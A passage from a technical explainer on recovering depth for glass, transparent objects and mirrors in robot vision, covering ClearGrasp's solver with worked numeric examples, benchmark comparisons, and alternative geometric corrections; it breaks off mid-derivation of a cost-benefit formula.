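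Ultrasound is a good complement because it responds to the surface itself, regardless of the surroundings. An empty door frame and one with a very clean pane can look the same to a camera, and Ojala and colleagues found that their network couldn't reliably tell them apart. An ultrasound reading at the distance of the frame indicates a pane, and a much longer one suggests an opening. Ultrasound can also reveal a mirror where the camera image appears to show another room. A general confidence score is still worth monitoring on both robots for failures that neither detector covers, such as a dirty lens, but a high score should never cancel a mark from the glass detector.

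## ClearGrasp, a complete pipeline step by step

ClearGrasp, from Sajjan and colleagues at Synthesis.ai, Google and Columbia University, is an early system that detects glass, corrects its depth, and passes the result to a robot. Its base model is an ordinary RGB-D camera, which records a colour image and a depth map of the same scene. The pipeline has five steps.

1. A network marks the transparent pixels in the colour image.
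2. A second network estimates the surface normal at each pixel, which is the direction the surface faces.
3. A third network finds the edges where depth jumps and the edges where objects touch.
4. The software deletes every depth reading inside the mask.
5. A solver refills the gap, taking the shape from the normals and the position from the depth that remains around it.

The solver is not learned, but three networks predict the mask, normals and edges it uses, so an error in any of these predictions passes straight into the depth map.

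This division of labour rests on the conjecture that highlights and distortions are better evidence of which way glass faces than of how far away it is, because they change with the curvature of its surface. The camera already measures distance well on the table and other matt surfaces, so the pipeline uses those measurements for distance.

### The networks and their training images

All three networks share one design, DeepLabv3+, a standard network for labelling pixels, and take only the colour image as input. In *Deep Depth Completion of a Single RGB-D Image*, Zhang and Funkhouser (2018) had already found that leaving out the depth map makes the predicted normals more accurate. They developed the solver that ClearGrasp uses, originally to fill holes in depth maps of rooms. The median error of their network's normals was about 17 degrees with colour alone and rose to about 23 degrees when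 they added the raw depth. They suspect that a network given depth learns to interpolate the readings, which doesn't help in the middle of a large hole. Using colour alone also means that a new depth camera doesn't require a new network.

Sajjan and colleagues trained on more than 50,000 rendered images because rendering provides the true shape of every transparent object. The images showed five plastic objects dropped onto a flat surface, and the full dataset used 33 lighting environments and 65 ground textures. The team held back four more objects for testing. They also trained on photographs of real rooms, which have no usable depth for transparent objects but show real walls and furniture. In real test images, the estimated surface normals were within 30 degrees of the truth on 32% of transparent-object pixels after training on room photographs alone, 70% after training on rendered images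 alone, and 76% after training on both.

The edge network sorts pixels into three classes. An occlusion boundary is an edge where depth jumps, such as the rim of a glass against a distant wall. A contact edge is a line where two objects touch, such as the foot of the glass on the table, and depth is continuous across it. All other pixels are non-edges. The solver uses only the occlusion boundaries. The training labels include contact edges because both kinds of edge look alike in a colour image, and a network trained to detect only one kind tends to draw a boundary around the whole glass. That boundary would separate the glass from the table, and the solver has to get the glass's depth from the table.

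### The formula that the solver minimises

The solver looks for the depth map D with the lowest total error

E = λ_D·E_D + λ_S·E_S + λ_N·E_N·B.

Zhang and Funkhouser define its parts as sums over pixels p and their neighbours q:

- E_D = Σ (D(p) − D₀(p))², taken over pixels that still have a camera reading D₀(p). It penalises departures from the measured depth.
- E_S = Σ (D(p) − D(q))². It penalises any difference in depth between neighbours.
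- E_N = Σ ⟨v(p, q), N(p)⟩². Here N(p) is the estimated normal, v(p, q) is the line in space from the surface point at p to the one at q, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. If the line lies in the surface, it is perpendicular to the normal and the product is zero.

B is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each normal term. It is near 1 on an unbroken surface and falls towards 0 where the network predicts an occlusion boundary, because the slope of a glass at its rim is unrelated to the depth of the wall behind it.

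The normal term is the one that carries shape into the gap. Let r(p) be the direction of the camera's line of sight through pixel p, scaled so that the surface point lies at D(p)·r(p). The dot product is then

⟨v(p, q), N(p)⟩ = D(q)·⟨r(q), N(p)⟩ − D(p)·⟨r(p), N(p)⟩,

and setting it to zero fixes the ratio of the two depths. With the 700-pixel focal length of the earlier example, a surface at 0.60 m that slopes away at 45 degrees gets about 0.86 mm farther from one pixel to the next. Since the normals fix only ratios, they fit equally well if every depth in the image doubles. A large glass far away and a small one close up can have identical normals, so at least one measured depth has to set the scale.

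The weights are 1000 for E_D, 0.001 for E_S and 1 for E_N, which Sajjan and colleagues kept from the original solver. A 1 cm departure from a camera reading adds 0.1 to the total, a 1 cm mismatch with a normal adds 0.0001, and a 1 cm difference in depth between neighbours adds 0.0000001. In practice the solver holds the camera readings almost fixed, follows the normals where there are no readings, and flattens the depth only where neither constrains it.

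To measure an angle, the normal term should divide v by its length, but Zhang and Funkhouser left the division out. Without it, the term shrinks as depths get smaller, which could pull the whole scene towards the camera. The heavily weighted data term prevents this. Omitting the division makes every squared quantity linear in the unknown depths, so the minimum is the solution of a set of linear equations, one per pixel, each involving only that pixel and its neighbours. Cholesky factorization, a standard method for such sparse systems, finds the single global minimum directly, without an initial guess.

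### A row of five pixels

A row of five pixels illustrates how the solver works. The two outer pixels show the table, where the camera reads 0.60 m. The middle three show glass, and the software has deleted their readings. The normals imply that depth changes by −0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.02 m from each pixel to the next. Real steps are far smaller, but these make the arithmetic easier to read. No boundary crosses the row, so B is 1 throughout.

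Applying the steps from the left gives depths of 0.60, 0.58, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.60 m. The last value agrees with the camera's reading on the right, so the data and normal terms are both zero. The smoothness term is smallest for a flat row, but its weight is so low that it moves the depths by only hundredths of a millimetre.

Now suppose that the detector misses the middle pixel and leaves a reading of 0.70 m from the wall behind the glass.

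| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth (m) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Solution, wrong reading deleted | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Solution, wrong reading kept | 0.60 | 0.645 | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.60 |

Moving the middle pixel back to its true depth would add 1000 × 0.13², or 16.9, to the total error. Keeping it at 0.70 m and bending the surface to meet it adds only 0.0169, so the solver moves it by only about a tenth of a millimetre. Two normal terms then constrain pixel 2. The step from the left puts it at 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 m, and the step towards the middle puts it at 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71 m. The terms have equal weight, so pixel 2 ends up at the average, 0.645 m. The same happens to pixel 4, so one missed pixel leaves three pixels with the wrong depth.

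A smaller data weight would not solve this, because it would loosen the fit to every camera reading, both the 0.70 m on the glass and the 0.60 m on the table. The wrong readings must be removed before the solver starts. In a full image, a single wrong reading does less damage than in this row because each pixel has more neighbours constraining it, but a missed patch of wrong readings still pulls the surrounding depths toward its false values.

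The same effect occurs in real depth maps. *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,524 test images from TransCG, a large dataset of real transparent objects. Only 19% of the pixels on the objects had no reading, and the depths the camera did return were wrong by 32.1 mm on average. PSD, a completion method that treats existing readings as reliable, changed none of them by more than a millimetre, so the average error stayed at 32.1 mm. A similar method, BP-Net, corrected fewer than 1% of the readings that were off by more than 20 mm. Both methods are newer than ClearGrasp's solver and use learned networks, so a more modern way of filling holes does not remove the need to deal with false readings.

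### What the mask and the contact edges contribute

Sajjan and colleagues photographed real transparent objects for their tests, then replaced each one with an identical spray-painted copy so that the camera could measure its true depth. The benchmark has 173 images of the five training objects and 113 of five new ones. To find out what each part of the pipeline adds, they removed parts one at a time and measured the error on the training objects, counting only transparent pixels.

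| Version | Root mean square error (m) | Median relative error | Pixels within a ratio of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ClearGrasp | 0.038 | 4.8% | 72.9% |
| Without extra training weight on edges | 0.049 | 7.5% | 51.8% |
| Without the mask | 0.054 | 8.0% | 44.5% |
| Without contact edges | 0.061 | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| Original hole-filling method | 0.054 | 8.1% | 44.5% |
| DenseDepth (depth from colour alone) | 0.270 | 42.8% | 18.7% |

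Deleting the false readings cuts the root mean square error from 0.054 to 0.038 m, but only when the pipeline also uses contact edges. With the mask alone, the error is 0.061 m, which is worse than the original method that uses neither. Contact edges alone give the same error as the original. Deletion removes the only depth readings on the glass, and if the edge network then draws a boundary around the object, the solver has no path from the table into the gap. A pipeline that deletes depth therefore has to leave a path for good depth to reach the gap.

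DenseDepth estimates depth directly from the colour image, and the team trained it on the same images as ClearGrasp. Its much larger error supports correcting the camera's depth instead of estimating all depth from scratch. However, DenseDepth represents the single-image networks of 2019, not current ones.

The solver's original tests in rooms support the choice to predict normals. Zhang and Funkhouser measured the median relative error on pixels where the camera had returned no depth. It was 16.7% when the network predicted depth itself, 12.3% when it predicted differences in depth between neighbouring pixels, and 11.0% when it predicted normals. Adding the boundary weight B reduced the error with normals to 8.9%. The best hand-designed filling method they tried reached 10.3%, so in ordinary rooms the learned normals bring a useful but moderate gain.

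In the main results, ClearGrasp had a lower error on the new objects (0.028 m) than on the familiar ones (0.039 m). Sajjan and colleagues point out that the new objects are smaller, which limits how far the depth can drift, and that three of them are made of thick glass, which bends light more visibly than thin plastic. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that unfamiliar transparent objects are easier in general.

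### A mask that marks too much

On rendered images, the mask closely matches the true outline, with an intersection over union of 0.93 for known objects and 0.94 for new ones. On real images, this falls to 0.63 for known objects and 0.58 for new ones, while recall stays above 96% for both. Based on these averages, the detector wrongly marks roughly 53 pixels for every 100 pixels of glass on known objects, and 67 on new ones.

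These surplus pixels do less harm than missed ones would, but they still remove readings at the foot of the glass, where the solver depends on them most. The 0.038 m also excludes any error they cause on the table, because it covers only transparent pixels. A robot that has to set something down beside the glass would need that error measured too.

### The grasp trials

The robot experiment tested whether the corrected depth is good enough for grasping. The team put piles of three to five transparent objects on a table, and a network predicted the chance of a successful grasp at every pixel to choose where the robot should grasp. They trained this network separately with and without ClearGrasp, using 500 practice attempts for each condition, and then ran 50 test attempts for each.

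With a parallel-jaw gripper, success rose from 12% to 72% (6 to 36 of 50 attempts). With a suction cup, it rose from 64% to 86% (32 to 43 of 50). The percentages are rough with so few attempts, but the improvement for the jaws is too large to be due to chance. Suction probably starts higher because a cup coming down from above can still touch the object when the depth is somewhat off, while jaws have to close at the right height.

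Separate training makes the comparison fairer, because the grasping network could learn to work around the faults in the raw depth. However, the trials do not isolate the value of ClearGrasp's depth, because the grasping network also received its surface normals, which by themselves indicate where an object is flat enough for a suction cup. Hu and colleagues later reached 91% success over 100 attempts, with a different robot, different glassware and a stricter definition of success.

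### Where the pipeline fails

The most serious failure is the enclosed region already mentioned, which an occlusion boundary cuts off from all trusted depth. The result is unstable, as the five-pixel row shows if there is a boundary on either side of the three glass pixels, so that B is 0 on the two outer steps. The normals still place the middle glass pixel 1 cm nearer than the outer two, but only the tiny smoothness term links the glass to the table. That term sets the outer glass pixels level with the table, at 0.60 m, regardless of their true depth. If the edge network outputs a probability of 0.01 instead of 0 on one of the two steps, the glass surface moves by nearly 2 cm, which puts the outer glass pixels at about 0.583 m.

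Zhang and Funkhouser describe this case with the example of a wall visible only through a window. They judged it rare because a region of a room is unlikely both to have a boundary all around it and to lack any depth reading. ClearGrasp makes it common by deleting every reading on the glass. Sajjan and colleagues show two examples. One is a bottle with its foot hidden, like the glass behind the box in the earlier example. In the other, the camera looks into a drinking glass, and the rim forms a closed boundary around the inside. The edge network detects the rim correctly, so better training would not help, and the system needs another source of depth or a fallback.

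Clutter causes a different kind of failure. Where several transparent objects overlap, the networks have trouble predicting both the normals and the boundaries. They also have trouble when the background changes partway across an object, as with a bottle at the edge of a table or partly in front of an opaque box. In the failures the paper shows, most of the depth error comes from wrongly predicted boundaries.

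Glass focuses strong directional light into bright patterns on the table, called caustics, and the detector sometimes marks these patterns, or the shadow around them, as glass. The team suspects that it relies on highlights as a sign of glass and mistakes caustics for them. Their renderer did not simulate caustics accurately, so the detector had little chance to learn the difference from the training images. Pasting random bright patches into those images helped but did not solve the problem. The photographers used soft ambient light to avoid sharp caustics in the benchmark, so its results understate the problem. A laboratory bench under a spotlight or next to a sunny window would be a harder test than any in the published figures.

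### Slow, and sensitive to the normals

Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023) write in *TransTouch* that ClearGrasp's global optimization takes too long for real tasks and is highly sensitive to the predicted normals. Hu and colleagues also consider the pipeline too slow for real-time grasping, and *RGB-D Local Implicit Function for Depth Completion of Transparent Objects* (2021) says the optimization requires a lot of computation.

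In the solver's original tests, the networks took about 0.3 seconds per image on a graphics card, and the solver took another 1.5 seconds on a processor. *FDCT* (2023) lists 2.3 seconds per image for the whole of ClearGrasp, and 934 MB for its networks. A two-second delay is acceptable for a robot that takes one picture before each grasp, but not for a moving camera. Before ClearGrasp appeared, *Indoor Depth Completion with Boundary Consistency and Self-Attention* (2019) had already replaced the solver with a network, partly for speed.

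The effect of errors in the normals depends on where the trusted depth lies. Suppose every step in the five-pixel row is 0.005 m too large. If there is a reading at both ends, the steps should add up to zero but don't, so the solver spreads the discrepancy evenly over them and recovers the correct depths. With a reading only on the left, nothing cancels the error, and the last pixel comes out at 0.62 m instead of 0.60 m.

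A glass standing on a table is usually in the second situation. Its foot touches the table, but its sides and rim are occlusion boundaries, so errors in the normals build up from the foot to the rim. ClearGrasp's normals had a median error of 18.7 degrees on real images of known objects. If the whole side of a 10 cm glass were tilted by that much, its rim would be about 3.4 cm out of place. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but the normals still matter a great deal, because errors this large would leave the depth centimetres off even with a perfect mask.

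Some later papers still credit or reuse the solver. *TransDiff* (2025), which presents a learned alternative, attributes ClearGrasp's still competitive results to the global optimization and geometric cues. *RIC* (2023) uses the solver, with the same weights as ClearGrasp, to fill in missing depth while reconstructing whole scenes. It retrained only the networks for normals and boundaries, on household objects. An advantage of a non-learned corrector is that an engineer can replace a network without retraining the step after it.

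### Comparison with newer methods

Newer learned correctors are more accurate than ClearGrasp. *DidSee* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on TransCG. ClearGrasp has a root mean square error of 0.054 m, the six other earlier methods range from 0.013 to 0.026 m, and DidSee, which adapts an image-generating network to output depth, reaches 0.011 m. The share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a ratio of 1.05 of the true depth rises from 50% for ClearGrasp to 94% for DidSee. ClearGrasp's results were probably carried over from *FDCT*, published two years earlier, because the two rows are identical, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt about the ranking. The comparison does not show that ClearGrasp's solver causes the larger error, since the networks and their training differ too. *RGB-D Local Implicit Function for Depth Completion of Transparent Objects*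 provides a closer to like-for-like test. It reports that its learned method outperformed the alternatives, including ClearGrasp, even after all of them had trained on the same data. The benchmark *ClearPose* (2022) left ClearGrasp out because the two methods it tested had already proved more accurate.

Error scores are mainly meaningful when compared within one table, because the choice of images, image size, pixels and training data can all change them. On ClearGrasp's own dataset, *TransDiff* reports an error of 0.048 m for ClearGrasp. Hu and colleagues report 0.054 m for ClearGrasp on the real test images and 0.043 m for their own method. Their method is clearly better than ClearGrasp in that table, but it would look worse if compared with the 0.038 m that Sajjan and colleagues published for ClearGrasp. Wang and colleagues report 21.45 mm on ClearGrasp's real images for SeeClear combined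 with Depth Anything V3, and 24.03 mm for Depth Anything V3 alone, but they used their own test procedure.

The newest of these methods, by Fu and colleagues, keeps the mask but replaces the solver. A network first estimates depth from the colour image, the raw depth, the mask and the output of Depth Anything V2. The method then considers 24 candidate depths for each pixel in each of three ranges, one covering the whole workspace and two closer to the first estimate, and a network revises the depth in eight rounds. It uses the raw reading as one input among several and lets the result differ from it, whereas ClearGrasp deletes the reading. The method brought 90% of the readings that were wrong by more than 20 mm to within 20 mm of the true depth, and reduced the average error on pixels with a reading from 32.1 to 5.6 mm.

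Those results assume a good detector, because TransCG supplied the masks. They also come from the dataset the method was trained on. The method's mean absolute error over all transparent pixels in TransCG is 6.8 mm. On four datasets it was not trained on, and with slightly different averaging, the error was 33, 36, 73 and 122 mm. Fu and colleagues did not run ClearGrasp on any of the five datasets, so we don't know whether explicit geometry holds up better than a learned corrector in unfamiliar scenes. They also acknowledge a limit of both approaches: when a clear object stands in front of a uniform background, a single image may contain almost no trace of its outline, and even a person could not tell its exact shape.

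## Other corrections by geometry and image editing

ClearGrasp's solver reconstructs the glass pixel by pixel, starting from the table, so a false boundary or a run of bad normals can make its depth estimates wrong. Other correctors avoid this by assuming more about the object. If the object is flat, a few good readings on its frame determine the depth of every pixel. If the robot has a 3D model of the object, its outline can be enough to recover the depth. Software can also repaint the glass so that a stereo matcher can process it like an opaque object, or take its shape from a network that estimates depth from a single image. All of these corrections need a mask, and all of them can fail even when the mask is perfect.

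### Fitting a plane to a window or mirror

The frame around a window or mirror is usually wood, metal or painted wall, which a depth camera can measure. The corrector collects the depth readings just outside the mask, fits a plane to them, and gives each masked pixel the depth at which its line of sight meets that plane.

As in the table-plane test, the disparity of a plane varies linearly across the image:

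d(x, y) = px + qy + r.

Three frame points that do not lie on one line determine p, q and r. For example, suppose the earlier stereo camera sees an upright glass door at an angle. Disparity is 35 divided by the depth in metres, and x and y are measured in pixels from the image centre.

| Frame point | x | y | Depth (m) | Disparity (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | −210 | −140 | 2.00 | 17.5 |
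| Bottom left | −210 | 140 | 2.00 | 17.5 |
| Top right | 210 | −140 | 2.50 | 14.0 |

The two left-hand points differ only in y and have the same disparity, so q is 0. Moving 420 pixels to the right lowers the disparity by 3.5, so p is −3.5 / 420, or about −0.0083. Substituting any of the points then gives r = 15.75. The disparity at the centre of the door is 15.75 pixels, so the depth there is 35 / 15.75 = 2.22 m. If the camera had matched a wall 4 m away through the glass, the plane would remove an error of almost 1.8 m. Averaging the depths of the left and right sides would give 2.25 m, which is slightly too far because disparity, not depth, changes linearly across the image.

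The frame points need to be well spread out. Suppose only the left upright is in view and its points cover a strip 20 pixels wide. An error of half a pixel in disparity across the strip grows to 10.5 pixels at the right-hand side of the door. The true disparity there is 14 pixels, so the computed depth could be 1.43 m or 10 m instead of 2.50 m. A robot close to a glass wall often has this view, and a better mask would not reduce the error.

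In *Glass object localization by joint inference of boundary and depth*, Wang, He and Barnes (2012) combined colour and depth from one viewpoint to find a glass object's boundary and interior together, then filled in the missing depth. They tested the method on 43 glass objects. Filling gaps handles only missing depth, while a plane through the frame also handles wrong depth because it ignores every reading inside the mask.

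In *Mirror3D*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2021) used plane fitting to build reference data for mirrors. They drew masks around mirrors in three existing collections of indoor images and used RANSAC to fit a plane to the depth along each mask's border. An annotator then checked the plane against the 3D points and, where the fit was poor, picked three points by hand and adjusted the result. This took about 20 seconds per mirror and produced 7,011 planes, although some scenes were too noisy to fit a plane.

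Their automatic corrector, Mirror3DNet, relies less on the border. A network outlines the mirror and predicts its normal by choosing one of ten typical orientations and refining it. The average depth in a 25-pixel border around the mask sets the plane's distance, and the depth of each mirror pixel follows from geometry.

Tan and colleagues trained the network on Matterport3D and tested it on Kinect images of mirrors from NYUv2. The root mean square error fell from 1.272 to 0.766 m on the mirrors and from 0.424 to 0.363 m over whole images, but it rose from 0.022 to 0.168 m on all other pixels. The corrector is supposed to change only mirror pixels, so the increase elsewhere probably comes from predicted masks that extend past the mirror's frame. On test images from Matterport3D itself, the error on mirrors fell from 2.676 to 1.249 m, while the error elsewhere, already large, stayed at about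 0.95 m.

A perfect mask would prevent the spill but would probably leave much of the error on the mirrors. The network's average precision at outlining mirrors on Matterport3D fell from 0.464 to 0.256 when correct detections also needed a normal within 30 degrees of the truth, so many of the normals must be off by more than that. On a mirror 1 m wide that faces the camera, a 30-degree error changes the depth at each side by about 29 cm.

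Such a correction can make depth more accurate but score worse if the reference depth contains the original errors. When the researchers scored the NYUv2 results against the raw sensor depth, as earlier benchmarks had done, the uncorrected depth had an error of zero by definition, while the corrected mirror depth had an error of 0.784 m.

Using the border also assumes that whatever surrounds the mirror is at the mirror's depth. Suppose a free-standing mirror is 2 m away, has a frame 5 pixels wide, and stands in front of a wall at 3 m. The frame fills about a fifth of a 25-pixel border, so the average depth is 2.8 m, 80 cm too far. RANSAC would do worse and put the mirror at 3 m, because four fifths of the points lie on the wall. In tests by Tan and colleagues, border widths of 15, 25 and 35 pixels gave almost the same error, perhaps because most household mirrors hang flat against a wall.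 They also list the assumption that the mirror is flat as a limitation.

Kim, Shin and Oh (2026), in *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis*, fit a plane to points inside the mirror instead of using its border. They paint the mirror a single colour in the image, have a network predict a 3D point for every pixel, and fit the plane by RANSAC. The fit is less sensitive to errors in the mask because no step depends on the exact position of the mirror's edge. They use the plane to generate new views of a room, but the same steps would suit a depth pipeline if the network's 3D points had the right scale.

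### Repainting the glass for the stereo matcher

Repainting edits the input images and leaves the stereo software unchanged. TA-Stereo, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2023, uses a mask to find the transparent region and repaints it so that the matcher can treat it as an opaque surface. *Multi-Label Stereo Matching for Transparent Scene Depth Estimation* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the new texture as coming from the surrounding objects. The TA-Stereo paper reported more accurate disparities on transparent objects in a set of 260 images. SeeClear, described earlier as a segmentation method, also repaints the glass, but it uses a trained network and does so to help estimate depth from a single image.

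The estimated depth depends largely on where the texture comes from. Suppose the software copies a patch of door frame with a disparity of 17.5 pixels and pastes it 100 pixels further right in both images. The pasted patch still has a disparity of 17.5 pixels, so a matcher that relies on texture gives the pane the depth of that part of the frame. If the patch moves 100 pixels in the left image but 103 in the right, the disparity falls to 14.5 pixels and the depth changes from 2.00 to 2.41 m. The edits to the two images therefore have to agree closely, and even then the resulting depth is not a measurement of the pane itself.

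Repainting from the surroundings thus assumes that the glass is at about the same depth as the objects next to it. This is reasonable for a window in a wall or car door, but wrong for the drinking glass at 0.50 m in front of a wall at 0.60 m. Even with a perfect mask, if the paint is copied from the wall, the matcher finds the wall's disparity again and the 10 cm error remains. A modern stereo network may do somewhat better because it also uses outlines and the wider scene, but the painted texture would still bias it toward the wrong depth.

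Liu and colleagues call TA-Stereo effective but object to the computation needed to run segmentation, image editing and stereo matching one after another. Their network predicts two disparities for each pixel, one for the glass and one for what lies behind it. It also predicts a correlation between them, which should be near 0 on glass and near 1 elsewhere. Where the correlation is high, the network merges the two disparities.

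### Aligning single-image depth with stereo

A network that estimates depth from a single image does not compare two views, so surfaces without a reliable stereo match affect it less. Its output often has the right shape but no units. To convert its values to disparities, the software must multiply them by an unknown scale and add an unknown shift. It can estimate both from the stereo disparities outside the mask.

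Let m(p) be the single-image estimate at pixel p, in a form that increases with disparity, and let d(p) be the stereo disparity. The software chooses the scale α and the shift β that minimise

Σ (α·m(p) + β − d(p))²,

summed over the pixels outside the mask. This is ordinary linear regression, with the solution

α = Σ (m(p) − m̄)(d(p) − d̄) / Σ (m(p) − m̄)² and β = d̄ − α·m̄,

where m̄ and d̄ are the averages over the same pixels. Inside the mask, the software then replaces the stereo disparity with α·m(p) + β.

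Four trusted pixels are enough for an example:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image estimate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stereo disparity (pixels) | 50 | 56 | 59 | 65 |
| Disparity after alignment (pixels) | 50.3 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 64.7 |

The averages are 2.5 and 57.5. The numerator of α is 24 and the denominator is 5, so α = 4.8 and β = 57.5 − 4.8 × 2.5 = 45.5. If the single-image estimate on the drinking glass is 5, the glass's disparity is 4.8 × 5 + 45.5 = 69.5 pixels. That corresponds to a depth of 0.504 m, within half a centimetre of the true value.

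The alignment can't repair a wrong shape from the single-image network. If the network gives the glass the same value as the wall behind it, about 2.7 in this example, the aligned disparity is 58.5 pixels and the depth is 0.60 m, the same wrong depth that the correction was meant to remove. This is a realistic risk because Depth Anything v1-L followed the background in most of the ambiguous glass photographs of Xu and colleagues. Painting the glass before running the network reduces this risk.

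The trusted pixels also need to cover a range of depths. When they all lie on a wall that faces the camera, the denominator of α is close to zero, and small errors determine the result. For example, if the only trusted values are 2.6 and 2.7, with disparities of 58 and 59 pixels, the fit gives α = 10 and β = 32, which puts the glass at 82 pixels, or 0.43 m. The alignment also fails if the network compresses depth in one part of the scene more than in another, because one scale and one shift apply to the whole image.

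*Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces* (Costanzino, Zama Ramirez and colleagues, 2023) used this alignment to make training labels, not to correct depth at run time, so its results are indirect evidence for a run-time corrector. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) uses single-image knowledge at run time, but feeds it into the stereo network instead of aligning two finished depth maps. In a handful of selected driving scenes, it recovers the windows of buildings and cars where other stereo networks fail, but these examples don't measure the size of the benefit.

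### Textured paint and flat paint

Costanzino and colleagues also tried repainting for stereo, and their result seems to contradict TA-Stereo's. To train stereo networks on transparent and mirror surfaces, they compared two ways of making labels without measuring true depth.

To make the painted-pair labels, they filled the transparent and mirror surfaces in both images with a constant colour and ran the stereo network on the edited pair. Their masks covered only the left images, so they used the true disparities to transfer each mask to the right image. To make the merged labels, they painted only the left image and ran DPT, a single-image network, on it. They aligned the result by scale and shift, used it inside the mask, and kept the stereo network's output elsewhere.

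They trained two stereo networks, RAFT-Stereo and CREStereo, on each kind of label for the Booster training images, and tested them on unedited Booster test images. As a control, they trained each network on its own unmodified predictions. The table covers only transparent and mirror surfaces. Bad pixels are those with a disparity error above 2 pixels, and the mean disparity error is also in pixels.

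| Training labels | RAFT-Stereo, bad pixels | RAFT-Stereo, mean error | CREStereo, bad pixels | CREStereo, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 56.8% | 13.45 | 51.8% | 12.42 |
| Network's own predictions | 58.6% | 13.84 | 49.9% | 10.60 |
| Painted pairs | 57.1% | 8.48 | 49.5% | 11.94 |
| Merged | 47.5% | 5.83 | 36.9% | 5.02 |

The researchers describe the gain from painted pairs as negligible. That is fair for CREStereo, whose mean error was slightly lower when it trained on its own predictions instead. Painted pairs also raised CREStereo's mean error on ordinary surfaces from 1.14 to 2.72 pixels. But the description understates the gain for RAFT-Stereo, whose mean error on transparent and mirror surfaces fell by 37%. The share of bad pixels did not fall, so the labels removed some of the largest errors without making many more pixels accurate.

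A constant colour is hard to match because every candidate inside the painted region is equally good. If the region is 200 pixels wide in both images, each of its pixels in the left image has about 200 perfect matches on the same row of the right image. Only the region's outline still helps with matching. Costanzino and colleagues explain that stereo networks tend to interpret such textureless regions as flat surfaces, and they show a mirror whose label is a plane badly misaligned with its wall. The outline may account for RAFT-Stereo's partial gain, because the true disparities had placed it correctly in both images, but a run-time system would not have those disparities.

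TA-Stereo differs from this experiment in two important ways. It paints in texture from nearby objects, which gives the matcher features to match, whereas Costanzino and colleagues painted in a flat colour. Its gains are in disparities computed from the edited images, whereas the figures in the table are for networks trained on such disparities and then run on unedited images. Both results can be correct. The type of fill is the most likely reason the outcomes differ, but the studies also used different images. A proper comparison would test both fills with the same stereo network on the same scenes.

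Flat colour does work for DPT, because a single-image network can use the outline and the surrounding scene without matching the object's interior. The researchers painted each object in five random colours and took the median of the five depth estimates at each pixel, which protects against a colour that blends into the background. This explains why the merged labels succeeded. The labels also improved both networks on ordinary surfaces, reducing their mean errors to 0.96 pixels for RAFT-Stereo and 0.68 for CREStereo.

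### Fitting a known shape to the outline

A robot that handles a limited set of objects can store a 3D model of each one. The corrector moves and rotates the model until its projected outline matches the outline in the image, then uses the depth of the model's surface at every masked pixel. This method needs neither a depth reading on the glass nor a visible contact with the table.

The depth comes from the object's known size. For an upright glass that faces the camera,

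depth = focal length × real height / height in the image.

If the focal length is 700 pixels and a glass 10 cm tall is 140 pixels high in the image, the glass is 700 × 0.10 / 140 = 0.50 m from the camera. An error of one pixel in the image height changes the depth by less than 4 mm, so a clean outline gives a very accurate depth.

Lysenkov, Eruhimov and Bradski (2012), in *Recognition and Pose Estimation of Rigid Transparent Objects with a Kinect Sensor*, built a system of this kind. It creates the 3D model automatically during training and needs that model to recognise an object and estimate its position and orientation. They tested it as part of a robot grasping system in a home setting and reported higher success rates than earlier work. The accompanying software, wg-perception's *object_recognition_transparent_objects*, takes the model as a set of 3D points.

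The method worked despite opaque clutter around the object, but Lysenkov and colleagues say that it cannot handle hidden parts or overlapping transparent objects. For example, if a box covers the lowest 28 pixels of the glass, the visible part is 112 pixels high. If the fit treats this part as the whole glass, the formula gives a distance of 0.625 m instead of 0.50 m, even though the mask marks every visible glass pixel correctly. A better fit would match only the visible edges of the glass, but this requires first identifying which edges belong to the box.

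An object missing from the stored set causes a less obvious failure. A 12 cm glass of the same proportions at 0.60 m is also 140 pixels high in the image. A robot with only the 10 cm glass in its stored set finds a perfect fit and places the glass 10 cm too close. The table's position can reveal the mistake, because the fitted glass would hover above the surface or sink into it. The search in the table-plane test already required the glass to rest on the table.

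In *Seeing Glassware*, Phillips, Lecce and Daniilidis (2016) replace the stored model with the more general assumption that glassware is a surface of revolution, the shape a profile makes when it turns around an axis. They use two views to locate the axis separately from the profile, then recover the profile from the position and direction of the outline at points along it. They report results comparable to those for opaque objects, without training on the shapes. The assumption fits wine glasses and laboratory flasks, but it does not fit square bottles or mugs with handles.

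The corrections compare as follows. All of them also need a mask.

| Correction | Surface assumed | Inputs needed | Cost | Typical failure with a perfect mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane from the frame | Flat and level with its frame | Reliable depth at three or more well-spread frame points | A small calculation | The frame is mostly out of view, or the border shows a wall behind it |
| Repainting for stereo | At about the depth of its surroundings | Both colour images and nearby texture | Image editing before each stereo match | A free-standing glass takes the depth of the object that supplied the texture |
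| Single-image depth with scale and shift | Any shape that the single-image network estimates correctly | Single-image depth and reliable stereo over a range of depths | One more network and a linear fit | The network gives the background's depth, or all trusted pixels are at one depth |
| Known shape | Identical to a stored model | A 3D model and a clear outline | A model for each object and a search over positions | Another object hides part of the outline, or the glass is a different size |

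## Deciding when to correct, when to trust the base model and when to stop

A correction can go wrong even inside a perfect mask, and real masks contain errors. A pipeline that corrects every masked region will therefore make some accurate depth values worse while it fixes wrong ones. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the detector, the corrector and the robot's environment, and a short calculation combines these factors.

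### When correction lowers the mean error

Let p be the share of failure inputs among all inputs, r the detector's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that it marks as failures. The mean depth error on failure inputs is M without correction and C with it. On ordinary inputs, it is B without correction and A with it. An input can be an image, a region or a pixel, as long as all these quantities use the same unit.

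Without a corrector, the mean error is

E₀ = pM + (1 − p)B.

With one, the detected failure inputs move from M to C and the false alarms move from B to A:

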